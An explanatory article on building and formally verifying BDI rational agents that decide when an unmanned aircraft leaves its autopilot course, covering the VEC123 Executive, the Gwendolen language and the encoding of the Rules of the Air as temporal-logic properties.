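# Rational agents in autonomous aircraft: building and verifying the software that decides when to leave the autopilot's course and what to do instead

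## What an autopilot does, what a pilot decides, and how software can take over the deciding

An autopilot is a control system that flies an aircraft along a path someone else has chosen. The pilot sets a target, such as a heading, an altitude or a route of stored waypoints, and the autopilot calculates and makes the control movements needed to reach it. On a crewed aircraft, the pilot chooses the target and must notice if it becomes dangerous. On an aircraft with nobody aboard and a radio link to the ground that may fail, software may have to do both. One engineering approach gives the job to a *rational agent*, a small program that makes decisions for explicit reasons that people can inspect. Its designers use mathematical logic to check those decisions against the *Rules of the Air*, the legal rules of conduct for aircraft in flight and on the aerodrome.

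### Holding a course and choosing one

*Automated Flight Control*, a chapter in a pilot handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes how an autopilot turns an aircraft to a heading of 270 degrees, due west. The system reads the present heading and bank angle, works out the direction and size of the turn, and picks a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. Electromechanical devices called servos then move the control surfaces. When connected to a navigation computer, the autopilot can repeat this process from waypoint to waypoint along a whole route. No step checks whether west is a sensible direction. In heading mode, the autopilot disregards any stored route and will hold the selected heading, in the handbook's words, "until fuel starvation". If the pilot commands a climb that the engines cannot sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall. Pilots must therefore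 monitor the autopilot and be ready to fly by hand.

In his 2015 talk *Verifiable Autonomy*, the computer scientist Michael Fisher divides the work in much the same way. The autopilot keeps to a path, keeps the aircraft steady and plans a way round obstacles, while the human pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. Under US law, the eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* also gives the pilot the final word on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, it allows the pilot to depart from the operating rules as far as the emergency requires. Software that replaces a pilot therefore also has to determine when an emergency justifies departing from those rules.

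In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher (2023) distinguish between automatic systems, which follow a script, adaptive systems, which adjust continuously to their surroundings, and autonomous systems, which make their own decisions. In their example, a walking robot that takes shorter steps on ice is adaptive, and would be autonomous only if it could also leave its straight line to examine something of interest. By this standard, an autopilot that corrects for a crosswind is adaptive, while a program that abandons the route is autonomous. They concede that the line is often hard to draw.

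### Three events that "disengaging" can mean

To a pilot, disengaging the autopilot means switching it off. For an autonomous aircraft, the term needs the wider meaning of stopping the autopilot from following its current course. What the aircraft does next depends on who or what takes over.

When the agent leaves the planned course, often only the commands change and every system stays on. If another aircraft approaches head-on, for example, the agent drops the current route and commands a right turn. The *flight control system*, the software (autopilot included) that turns commands into movements of the controls, flies this turn like any other. Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, built a virtual aircraft that works this way. Their agent, the *Executive*, decides when to taxi,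 where to fly and what to tell air traffic control, and the flight control system works out the settings for the engine and control surfaces.

In a more drastic change, a *backup controller* takes over. This is a simpler, trusted controller that acts when a stated condition no longer holds. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds one to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot's ordinary navigation software uses probabilistic methods that can occasionally produce unsafe movements, so a separate safety program monitors the distance sensor and stops the robot when an obstacle comes within five centimetres.

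On 20 December 2025, a twin-turboprop King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. It had Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that can fly and land an aircraft without human help. The operator's chief executive said Autoland activated by itself once the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave it engaged, heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reported, and the aircraft landed safely. Autoland is far more elaborate than a program that stops a robot, but it too activated when a measured condition passed a limit.

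In the last event, which pilots already know, the autopilot disengages and a human must fly. US certification rules for large aeroplanes, in the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, require a quick-disengagement control on both control wheels, and a visual and audible warning that pilots cannot confuse with any other. The same rule forbids the system to create hazardous deviations in the flight path, but assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable time. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, point out that a remote operator will find it hard to recognise and solve a problem on the aircraft in time. If the link has failed, the operator cannot help at all.

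### The missing pilot in the safety argument

Before a new type of aircraft may fly in civil airspace, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that the aircraft meets the relevant standards, a process called certification. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, observe that the manufacturer of a crewed aircraft need not certify the pilot, because everyone assumes that a qualified crew will fly it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, add that safety analysts assume the human is benevolent and rarely look beyond that assumption.

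This assumption is built into the method. In the analysis that Patchett and colleagues describe, engineers ask whether the system might perform each function when it should not, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it wrongly. Those functions never included the pilot's decisions, so without a pilot, the analysis provides almost no guidance on the decisions that software must now make. Manufacturers were reluctant to build such aircraft without regulations, and regulators were reluctant to write regulations without aircraft to examine. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, by Costello and Xu at the University of Maryland, describes a similar problem, that no clear path existed for certifying a vehicle to make decisions that only qualified pilots may now make.

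UK guidance at the time called for unmanned aircraft to behave equivalently to manned ones. Nobody can specify this in general, because that would mean writing down everything a good pilot would do. But pilots must obey the Rules of the Air, so Webster and colleagues proposed in their 2011 paper to start by showing that the software's choices conform to those rules. They cautioned that conformity is one piece of evidence and does not amount to certification. The rules are also ambiguous in places, and they often presuppose *airmanship*, the good judgement expected of a competent pilot beyond the written text.

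The 2014 aircraft still takes its goals from a person, and its designers assume that a remote pilot can override it at any point. One modest use they had in mind was keeping the aircraft on its flight plan for a few seconds while a lost link comes back.

### Rational agents, beliefs, desires and intentions

Webster and colleagues define an agent as a computer system that can act on its own in its environment towards its objectives. This broad definition would include a neural network in charge of a vehicle, although the network's reasons for acting are often opaque. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore reserve the term *rational agent* for an agent that has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them if necessary.

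The most common way to build a rational agent is the *BDI* approach, which stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the information the agent holds about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what the agent is meant to bring about in the long run. Intentions are what it has committed to doing now. These terms are metaphors, and the designers of the virtual aircraft say explicitly that their software has no beliefs in the full human sense. They use the terms because people already think about behaviour this way, which makes the programs easier to write and explain.

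The programmer's main task is to supply *agent plans*. An agent plan is not a flight route. It is a rule with a triggering event, a condition and the steps to take. Fisher and his colleagues like to illustrate it with a meal, which in simplified notation looks like this:

```
event:      new goal: eat
condition:  believes has_money; believes no_food
steps:      goal: at_shop
            action: buy_food
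            goal: at_home
            action: eat
            new belief: eaten
```

If the agent acquires the goal of eating, and believes that it has money and no food, it adopts the goal of getting to the shop. Other plans deal with how to get there. Once there, it buys food, an action that another part of the system carries out, then goes home, eats, and records that it has eaten. The condition depends only on the agent's beliefs, so the agent will still go shopping if it has food at home but no record of it. The goal and the two beliefs are in the agent's memory, so anyone can look up why it went to the shop. In an aircraft, the triggering event might be a sensor's report of oncoming traffic, and the step might be a command to turn.

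### Checking every possible execution

*Model checking* tests whether every possible execution of a model or program satisfies a *property*, a requirement written as a logical formula. If an execution violates the property, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. Ordinary testing covers only a sample of the possible executions, so it cannot guarantee that the rest satisfy the property.

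Nobody could do this for the continuous physics of flight, where the number of situations may be infinite. The agent is easier to verify because it seldom deals with exact sensor readings. It receives alerts, such as whether a threshold has been reached, and moves among a limited number of separate states. The method therefore uses logic to verify the agent's decisions, and mathematical analysis and tests to check the control system and the hardware.

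The formulas need only a few symbols.

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| □p | always: p is true now and at every later moment |
| ◇p | eventually: p is true at some moment, now or later |
| p ⇒ q | p implies q: if p is true, so is q |
| ¬p | p is not true |
| B p | the agent believes p |
| G p | the agent has the goal p |
| I p | the agent intends p |
| A p | the agent does p |

The position of the "always" sign, □, changes a formula's meaning. The formula □(taxiing ⇒ clearance) means that whenever the aircraft is taxiing, it has clearance, while taxiing ⇒ □clearance means that if the aircraft is taxiing now, it will have clearance forever.

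The central requirement that Fisher, Dennis and Webster place on an agent, for any course of action φ, comes out as

□(B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ)

Aloud: at every moment, if the agent believes that φ will eventually lead to something bad, then the agent does not intend φ.

Proving this formula rules out deliberate danger but not accidents. An agent that is wrong about where the other aircraft is can satisfy the formula and still collide. The three defend the choice by arguing that engineers can never model the real world precisely, so no proof could cover the true effects of every action. They also argue that we judge people in a similar way: someone who takes account of all the information they have, and competently makes the safest decision they can, has behaved safely even if it turns out badly.

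That is useful, but a passenger would also want to know whether the agent recognises danger, because an agent that never formed any belief about danger would trivially satisfy the formula. The 2013 article therefore sets two tasks. The first, which its proofs address, is to show that the system chooses correctly given its beliefs. The second is to find out how accurate and reliable those beliefs are.

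A satellite controller illustrates this division in practice. Nobody can prove that a satellite will stay on its path, because a broken fuel line may vent and push it off. The group proved instead that whenever the agent believes it has left the path, it will form the intention to return. They also tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, it would always get back. That attempt failed, but it exposed several bugs, one of which could make the satellite try to reach two places at once if a new order arrived during the recovery.

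### The work from 2011 to 2026

Most of this research comes from one group, formed around Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster at the University of Liverpool, with aeronautical engineers there and at the Virtual Engineering Centre in nearby Daresbury. The group worked on satellites first and had published agent programs for them by 2010. Its first aircraft paper, in 2011, checked a simple agent against three Rules of the Air. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2012) combined this checking with flight simulation. By 2014 the group was checking twenty-three properties, including fifteen airmanship requirements drawn from interviews with experts. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) then proposed a roadmap for regulators,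 leading towards guidelines. Fisher and Dennis have since moved to the University of Manchester, where they set out the method in their 2023 book. The safety program on the nuclear-inspection robot uses the same agent language and model checker as the early aircraft work. The case for the approach has changed little. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for a robot's executive decisions because the checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), can examine the same code the agent will run. But *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a 2024 workshop in which Fisher and Dennis took part, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. It notes that symbolic programs such as BDI agents are often easier to verify, while systems that learn from data typically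 scale better.

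## Writing the agent that commands the autopilot

An agent that commands an autopilot should contain very little of the logic needed to fly the aircraft. Its designers therefore begin by dividing the aircraft's control system into layers and deciding which choices belong in the top one.

### Three layers

The bottom layer is hardware: sensors, engines and control surfaces. Above it is continuous control, which repeatedly measures or estimates the aircraft's state and corrects it. The agent is the top layer and makes the discrete choices. The same division applies to a satellite. A feedback controller can keep the thrust steady, but if a fuel line ruptures, another part has to recognise the failure and switch the valves to a spare line.

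Engineers can also put both kinds of decision into a single model, a *hybrid automaton*. In each of its states, equations describe how quantities such as speed change until some condition forces a jump to another state. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons for avoiding this approach. First, the values with which the automaton enters a state depend on the states before it, so a checker usually has to check the whole system at once, and a change to one part limits how much of an earlier check it can reuse. Second, the most common kind of hybrid automaton that can be checked allows only simple linear inequalities as conditions, so a single logical decision may need a chain of artificial steps. Third, it is hard to extract a plain account of why the system made a choice.

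Splitting the system has a price too, because the established tools for checking hybrid automata no longer apply easily.

### What the agent is told

Agents work with statements rather than the numbers that control systems use, so a component has to translate between them. In the group's satellite software, the abstraction engine turned a reading such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" into the belief that a thruster was broken, so the agent received a few important facts instead of a large volume of data. The engine also passed the agent's requests back down to the controllers.

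How much to leave out is a real design choice. Webster and colleagues give the example of a sensor that detects an aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8° at 161.3 knots. The agent could store this in any of three ways:

```
aircraft(541.2, 220.8, 161.3)     exact
aircraft(540, 220, 160)           rounded
safeSeparationFrom(aircraft)      a plain statement
```

A belief that records the exact sensor reading loses no information, but almost every new reading produces a new belief, and the agent's plans must do arithmetic. If the sensor covers distances up to 20,000 feet and speeds up to 300 knots, and rounds distance, heading and speed to the nearest ten, a single aircraft can still produce about two million different beliefs. A plain true-or-false statement has only two possible values, and a model checker can try both.

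However, the plain statement leaves out a lot of information. At 541.2 feet, the other aircraft is just outside a 500-foot limit, so the agent would believe the two aircraft are safely separated. But if the other aircraft is flying straight at the agent's, it will cross the limit in about 0.15 seconds. A sensible definition of "safely separated" would have to include the closing speed, and the engineer would have to write that definition into the translating software, which the agent's proof doesn't cover.

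A more detailed model of the airspace can make the check less thorough. Webster and colleagues point out that the simulated intruder in such a model might never approach head-on, and the checker would then never reach the agent's response. If the model has only a yes-or-no alert for a head-on approach, the checker tries "yes". But a rule that mentions 500 feet can only be checked in a model that includes distances. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models, from abstract to detailed.

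### VEC123 and its Executive

The virtual aircraft of 2014 had the registration VEC123, after the Virtual Engineering Centre. Its Executive divides a mission into eleven flight phases: waiting at the ramp, taxiing, holding short of the runway, lining up, ready for take-off, take-off, cruise, emergency avoid, approach, landing, and taxiing to the ramp at the destination. A normal flight goes through these in order, except for emergency avoid, which interrupts the sequence.

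The Executive gets its information from seven subsystems.

| Subsystem | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Messages to and from controllers, including clearances |
| Detect-and-avoid sensor | Warnings of nearby aircraft that pose a hazard |
| Environment | Weather, closed airspace and notices about aerodromes |
| Fuel | The fuel level |
| Navigation | The aircraft's position |
| Planner | Routes, worked out from position, destination and fuel |
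| Vehicle | The health of the aircraft's systems, and its flight phase |

The Executive *polls* the subsystems, which means that it requests a report from each one in turn and waits for the response. Its designers chose polling partly to prevent a burst of messages from overwhelming the Executive. Polling also reduces the number of situations that a model checker must explore. If seven subsystems could each report at any moment, their messages could arrive in 5,040 different orders, and the agent might behave differently in each. Polling fixes the order, although the answers can still vary.

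The drawback is that an urgent warning is not handled until its turn comes. The Executive also checks the detect-and-avoid sensor for warnings only during cruise and emergency avoid, which the designers treat as the airborne phases. But an aircraft on approach is airborne too, and a real one would need traffic warnings then.

The start-up code shows the style of the program. The Executive starts with the belief that its flight phase is unknown, so it queries the vehicle subsystem. When the reply is that the aircraft is at the ramp, the Executive requests the fuel level, its position, clearance to taxi and a taxi route, in that order. After most of these requests, it records a belief that it is waiting for the answer. Several plans only keep polling until that answer arrives.

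Because each subsystem is a separate module, the designers can remove one to see what happens. For example, they can remove the air traffic control module to study how the Executive behaves when it loses contact with controllers.

### Gwendolen and its reasoning cycle

The Executive's language, Gwendolen, came out of verification research. Dennis and Farwer explain in *Gwendolen* that they developed it to test a toolkit for building agent languages and the toolkit's connection to a model checker. Gwendolen is a BDI language, and *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces such languages to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning and to the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987.

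A Gwendolen program lists the agent's initial beliefs, its initial goals and its plans. Each plan has the form `event : { guard } <- deeds`, where the guard is the condition and the deeds are the steps. A plus sign adds a belief or goal, and a minus sign removes one. The two main kinds of goal are *achieve goals*, which the agent keeps working on until it believes they are true, and *perform goals*, which it carries out once, whatever the result.

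When the agent adopts a plan, the deeds go onto a stack, and this stack is what Gwendolen calls an intention. Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, describes a cycle of six stages that the agent repeats:

1. Select an intention to work on.
2. If its latest event still needs a plan, find every plan that matches the event and whose guard is true.
3. Choose one and put its deeds on the stack.
4. Carry out the top deed.
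5. Collect new perceptions and messages.
6. Turn the messages into events for later cycles.

By default, the agent chooses the first matching plan in the program, so swapping two plans can change how the aircraft behaves. The agent carries out only one deed per cycle, and it may work on another intention between two deeds of the same plan. To prevent this, a plan can begin with `lock` and end with `unlock`, which make the agent finish the sequence before it turns to another intention.

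The most important consequence for safety is that the agent ignores a new belief if no plan matches it. If no plan matches a new goal, the agent instead registers a problem, which other plans can address. Dennis reasons that most new beliefs need no response, but in an aircraft, a warning that the programmer forgot to provide for would produce no error and no action.

### From an alert to a turn and back

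In one simulated flight, VEC123 is cruising towards a waypoint when another aircraft approaches head-on. Simplified, the two plans that deal with it might look like this:

```
// An intruder appears during cruise
+intruder : { B flightPhase(cruise) } <-
    lock,                            // no other plan may interrupt
    -flightPhase(cruise),            // drop the old phase
    +flightPhase(emergencyAvoid),    // adopt the new one
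    send(veh, emergencyAvoid),       // tell the vehicle subsystem
    unlock;

// The sensor reports that the intruder has gone
+intruderGone : { B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid) } <-
    lock,
    -intruder, -intruderGone,        // clear both reports
    -flightPhase(emergencyAvoid),
    +flightPhase(cruise),
    send(veh, cruise),               // resume the route
    unlock;
```

Under the 2017 rules, if nothing else is waiting, the agent collects the sensor's message in the first cycle. In the second, a general-purpose plan turns the message into the belief `intruder`. In the third, the agent looks for plans that match the new belief, finds the first plan above, confirms that it believes the aircraft is in cruise, and carries out `lock`. It changes the phase in the fourth and fifth cycles and sends the command in the sixth. Without the lock, another plan could run after the agent had dropped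 the old phase but before it had adopted the new one, when it would believe that the aircraft was in no phase.

The Planner then works out a route to the right, round the intruder, and the flight control system flies it. When the sensor reports that the intruder is out of range, the second plan restores the cruise phase and the aircraft turns left to rejoin its original route.

The belief `intruder` means only that an aircraft is within 20,000 feet, whether or not it is on a collision course, because the simulation used a placeholder sensor. A programmer can also easily forget the line that clears both reports. The 2014 program had a fault of this kind, in which an old fuel reading stayed in the agent's memory.

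### Rules, state machines and MAPE-K

A plain list of if-then rules could also respond to an intruder, but BDI adds a record of what the agent has yet to finish. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) explains that a BDI agent stores the partly completed plans it has committed to, which help determine which new options it considers. VEC123's agent still has its goal of completing the mission after the intruder has gone.

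A *state machine* does have a memory, its current state, and engineers can draw the machine and check it. But each combination of circumstances needs its own state. Eleven phases already require 44 states if a fuel request and a clearance request can each be pending or not. A BDI program stores these three facts as separate beliefs, and each plan includes only the beliefs it needs. Dennis and colleagues say this makes the code shorter, because the engineer does not have to describe what to do in every possible configuration.

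BDI's advantage is mostly in writing the agent, because a model checker still has to explore every combination that can occur. Much of VEC123's published code also resembles a state machine, with guards that check the flight phase and deeds that change it. For a mission as orderly as this one, a well-designed state machine might do nearly as well. BDI is more useful when several goals compete, or when the agent must try another plan after the first has failed.

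*MAPE-K* comes from research on software that adapts itself. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and for the knowledge these four steps share. Farrell and colleagues describe it as a conceptual model for keeping a system within safe and stable limits, and BDI as a way of writing and running a program that pursues goals. A BDI agent can do the analysing and planning inside a MAPE-K loop, or the loop can supervise the agent, for instance by changing its goals when the battery runs low. An agent can also switch between several loops, one for each mode of a mission, or act as an independent safety system that blocks dangerous commands. Farrell and colleagues note that alternatives may suit some applications better, including behaviour trees, a common way to organise a robot's decisions.

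Although BDI is meant to make an agent's reasons explicit, its programs can leave out the goal behind an action. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) observe in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, the full version of a 2020 conference abstract, that plans triggered by a new belief usually have no goal attached. When a robot returns to its charger because of a low-battery warning, the program records the warning, but the purpose, keeping the battery above some level, exists only in the designer's mind. The avoidance plan above has the same defect, since it would record the intruder as the reason for the turn but not the aim of staying clear of it.

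Bordini and colleagues address this by attaching every plan to a goal and putting reactions inside the plan they serve, so that a reaction is available only while the agent is pursuing that goal. They added this to the BDI languages Jason and ASTRA, but not to Gwendolen, and tested it on a task in which one agent invites bids from others and awards a contract. Both new versions ran faster than the originals, although they acknowledge that the gain in Jason may be specific to this task.

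### How small the agent should be

Many of these design choices keep the agent small. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked Fisher how transparent such agents would remain as they grew. Fisher answered that high-level rules stay relatively transparent as they multiply, but that methods of proof do not scale as well, and verifying a very large agent would probably be infeasible. He hoped that 1,000 logical rules, or even 100, could do a job for which another kind of system might need 100,000 nodes. Lower modules would do the complicated planning, and the agent would choose among the plans they offered.

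Proof gets harder with each independent yes-or-no input, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, twenty have about a million and thirty about a billion, even before the checker considers the order in which the inputs change. Abstraction and polling both help keep these numbers down.

The claim about readability is weaker. A single Gwendolen plan is easy to follow, however large the program. But the program's overall behaviour also depends on the order of the plans, which beliefs earlier plans have removed, and which events no plan covers. Bordini and colleagues, who have long experience of such languages, complain that a plan library is usually just an unstructured collection. The leftover fuel reading supports their complaint, since the fault was a deletion missing from one plan among many. A program can be hard to follow even when each of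 its plans is readable, which is another reason to keep the agent small.

A small agent also leaves more for other components to get right. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right when two aircraft meet head-on, but VEC123's Executive only selects the emergency phase, and the Planner chooses the direction. The Executive's belief about an ordinary route is little more than an index number and figures for time, fuel and safety. Webster and colleagues state that they assume the Planner's routes avoid other aircraft and that the flight control system follows them. Fisher's argument is sound as a strategy for verifying the agent, but it works for the aircraft as a whole only if someone verifies the Planner by other means.

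### Where such agents run today

Researchers still build systems this way, mostly for robots. Autonomy and Verification distributes the group's toolset, which includes Gwendolen and a variant for systems that combine an agent with continuous control. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), a Gwendolen agent is one module of a robot. It makes the robot's high-level decisions and has separate plans for the different results of a movement command.

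*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes sending all information to a Central Executive, whereas VEC123's designers limited the flow of information. The Central Executive consists of a BDI agent and a component that explains the agent's decisions. If an inspector asked why the robot could not go to a certain place, the agent would attempt the instruction as a dry run and report what prevented it. The two designs' aims are compatible if the explainer stores the raw data and the agent reasons with the abstractions. The architecture's designers had not yet implemented it.

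VEC123 flew only in simulation. Webster and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Karim and Heinze on an agent-based controller for an unmanned aircraft, and Farrell and colleagues mention BDI mission scripts for drones and a small underwater vehicle. No certified aircraft is publicly known to have a BDI agent in command, but this doesn't rule one out, since Fisher told Muehlhauser that it is difficult to find out how commercial systems work inside. He believed, from conversations with aerospace and automotive engineers, that separate modules for high-level decisions were becoming more common, though their makers might not call them agents.

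## Turning the Rules of the Air into formulas

Before a model checker can test an agent against the Rules of the Air, an engineer has to rewrite each rule as a formula. The rules' drafters wrote for pilots, who can recognise a danger of collision and know when an exception applies. The engineer must put this knowledge into the formula, leave it to the software that supplies the agent's beliefs, or drop it.

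### Three rules from 2011

Webster and colleagues began with UK regulations from 2007, but found the full text, at about 15,000 words, too long to formalise in one study. Some rules also depend on ideas that are hard to express in logic, such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. They therefore chose three clear rules that matter on a simple flight, avoided any with specific heights or distances, and looked for rules that might conflict. The table gives the formulas with shortened names; ∧ means "and".

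| Rule | Legal text, abridged | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | If two aircraft meet head-on and may collide, "each shall alter its course to the right" | □(B approaching ⇒ B direction(right)) | Whenever the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes its own direction is right |
| Left turns | Near an aerodrome, "make all turns to the left" unless told otherwise | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)) | Whenever the agent believes it must change heading near an aerodrome, and has no belief that it may turn right, it does not believe its direction is right |
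| Taxiing | An aircraft "shall not taxi" on an aerodrome without permission | □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearance) | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |

The engineer translates the head-on rule into an implication from the situation that creates the duty, an aircraft approaching head-on, to the duty itself, a right turn. The engineer must then decide what each name in the formula covers. The legal text sets three conditions: the aircraft are head-on "or approximately so", they are in the air, and there is a danger of collision. The formula has only `approaching`, so the sensor software must determine whether all three are met. Similarly, `toldOtherwise` covers a controller's instruction, ground signals and the pattern of traffic at the aerodrome.

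One wrong symbol can reverse a rule. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an earlier technical report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues on the same work, prints the taxiing formula as □(B taxiing ⇒ ¬B taxiClearance). An agent that satisfied this would taxi only when it did not believe it had clearance. This is clearly a misprint, because the report gives the rule correctly for another checker. Such a mistake is usually caught, since a well-behaved agent fails the check and the engineer investigates. A formula that is too weak is more dangerous, because the agent passes and the engineer has no reason to recheck the formula.

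### When two rules conflict

Suppose an aircraft near an aerodrome is due to change heading when another approaches head-on. The head-on rule requires a right turn and the left-turn rule forbids one. The formulas in the table have the same conflict. If the agent believes that an object is approaching, that the aircraft must change heading and that the aircraft is near an aerodrome, but does not believe that it may turn right, the formulas require B direction(right) to be both true and false.

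Webster and colleagues had first written the rules for a simpler model of the aircraft and a different model checker, SPIN. In that version, the left-turn rule had an extra condition, ¬objectIsApproaching, so it applied only when no object was approaching. The version for the BDI agent lacks this condition, yet the agent passed both checks. It could do so only if it never held all the conflicting beliefs at once, probably because its program dealt with an approaching object first and set the change of heading aside.

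The priority was therefore in the program, not the formula. When the researchers deliberately removed it, the agent started to turn right to avoid the object, then turned left to navigate. The checker caught this with the head-on formula. But someone who reads only the two formulas cannot tell which rule should take priority. Writing the exemption into the formula lets a regulator see that choice and disagree with it.

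Engineers can also rank the rules explicitly. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) does this for the collision rules for ships. The duties to give way when crossing, overtaking or meeting head-on have equal priority, and the duty to hold course ranks below them. If a ship is holding course and the other ship turns in a way that creates a duty to give way, the give-way rule takes over.

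### The twenty-three properties of 2014

For the virtual aircraft VEC123, Webster and colleagues extended the list to twenty-three properties from four origins.

| Origin | Number | What the properties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 7 | Avoiding other aircraft (three rules), clearances, the 500-foot and 1,000-foot rules, weather at the destination |
| Airmanship, from interviews with experts | 14 | Polling each of the seven subsystems, pursuing the mission and then stopping, checking fuel before three stages of the flight, diverting round closed airspace (two versions) |
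| The 500-foot rule as a number | 1 | Distance from an intruding aircraft |
| Debugging | 1 | Deleting old fuel readings |

The article's introduction mentions fifteen airmanship requirements, but its list has fourteen. Some would seem too obvious to tell a pilot, such as the requirement to stop pursuing a mission once it is complete. Others replace a human quality with something a program can do. The duty to pay attention to air traffic control becomes □◇B polled(atc), which means that the agent never stops polling the air traffic control subsystem, though it could ignore every answer and still satisfy the formula.

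One property from each origin shows how the translation works in detail. The weather rule applies to an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio. It must not set off for an aerodrome inside a control zone if forecasts indicate visibility below 10 km or a cloud ceiling below 1,500 feet on arrival. Without the conditions that identify D as the destination, and with ∨ for "or", the formula is

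□((B atRamp ∧ B noContact(D) ∧ (B lowVisibility(D) ∨ B lowCloud(D)) ∧ controlZone(D)) ⇒ □B atRamp)

The formula means that whenever the agent is at the ramp and believes these things about its destination, then from that point on it will believe it is at the ramp. The beliefs `lowVisibility` and `lowCloud` replace the two numbers, so the software that produces those beliefs has to apply the right limits. The second □ also makes the formula stricter than the law. If fog at the destination clears an hour later, the formula still forbids the flight, although the law allows it. Replacing that □ with "until the forecast improves" would bring the formula closer to the law.

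The airmanship example concerns a notice of closed airspace, which obliges the commander to re-plan any route it affects. Webster and colleagues wrote two versions:

□(B closure ⇒ ◇B diverting)

□(B closure ⇒ ◇(A requestRoute(closure) ∧ ◇(B newRoute ∧ ◇A enactRoute)))

The shorter formula means that after a notice, the agent will eventually believe it is diverting. It doesn't connect the diversion to the closure, so a diversion for some other reason would also satisfy it. The longer formula requires the agent to send the details of the notice to the Planner, receive a new route, and then order the Planner to put it into effect. It is better evidence because it follows the steps a pilot would take. Neither formula establishes that the new route avoids the closed airspace, which the researchers assume the Planner will ensure.

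The numerical 500-foot rule has a very short formula:

□¬B separationUnsafe

The belief `separationUnsafe` appears when, and only when, the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, so the formula means that the agent never believes they are too close. The researchers checked it in an environment model that includes distances, and compared that model with a flight simulator. The 500-foot rule comes from the provisions on low flying and protects any "person, vessel, vehicle or structure". The rule about other aircraft forbids flying close enough to create a danger of collision, but gives no distance. Webster and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that a safe distance would be at least 500 feet.

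The last property came out of debugging:

□(B fuel(L, N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(L, N))

Here, L is the fuel level and N is the number of the reading. Whenever the agent believes a reading, it must eventually stop believing it. The Rules of the Air contain no such requirement, but without it the agent might keep two fuel levels in memory and approve a route for which it has too little fuel.

### What the translation loses

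*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), which discusses the group's work, makes the value of such a proof depend on two conditions: the formula must match the meaning of the rule, and the model must match the aircraft. Several of VEC123's formulas fall short of the first. The clearest case is

□(B intruder ⇒ ◇B phase(emergencyAvoid))

Webster and colleagues use this formula for three rules: the head-on rule, the rule that the commander must "take all possible measures" to avoid a collision even with clearance from air traffic control, and the rule against flying so close to another aircraft that it creates a danger of collision. They argue that the Executive can respond to an intruder only by changing the flight phase, so there is nothing more to prove. That is reasonable for this aircraft, but a regulator should count this as one proof rather than three. If a later version of the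 Executive could also warn the other pilot by radio, the "all possible measures" rule would need a longer formula.

The 2014 formula also omits the right turn. The 2011 formula required the agent to believe that its direction was to the right. The 2014 formula requires only that the agent eventually believe it is in the emergency-avoid phase, because the Planner now chooses the direction. An aircraft that turned left would still satisfy this formula. To show that the aircraft follows the legal rule, engineers would have to prove separately that the Planner's route goes right whenever the intruder is head-on.

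"Eventually" sets no deadline either. An agent that reacted ten minutes after the alert would pass, although the aircraft might have collided by then. Metric temporal logic adds a time limit to the operator, so ◇≤5 p means that p becomes true within five seconds. Finding the number is difficult. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, formalised the duties of pilots and controllers under the procedures of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Of the duties they covered, the source texts gave a deadline only for the pilot's response to a command from the onboard collision-avoidance system, which must come within five seconds. They had to choose the other limits themselves, such as thirty seconds for a pilot to repeat an instruction back.

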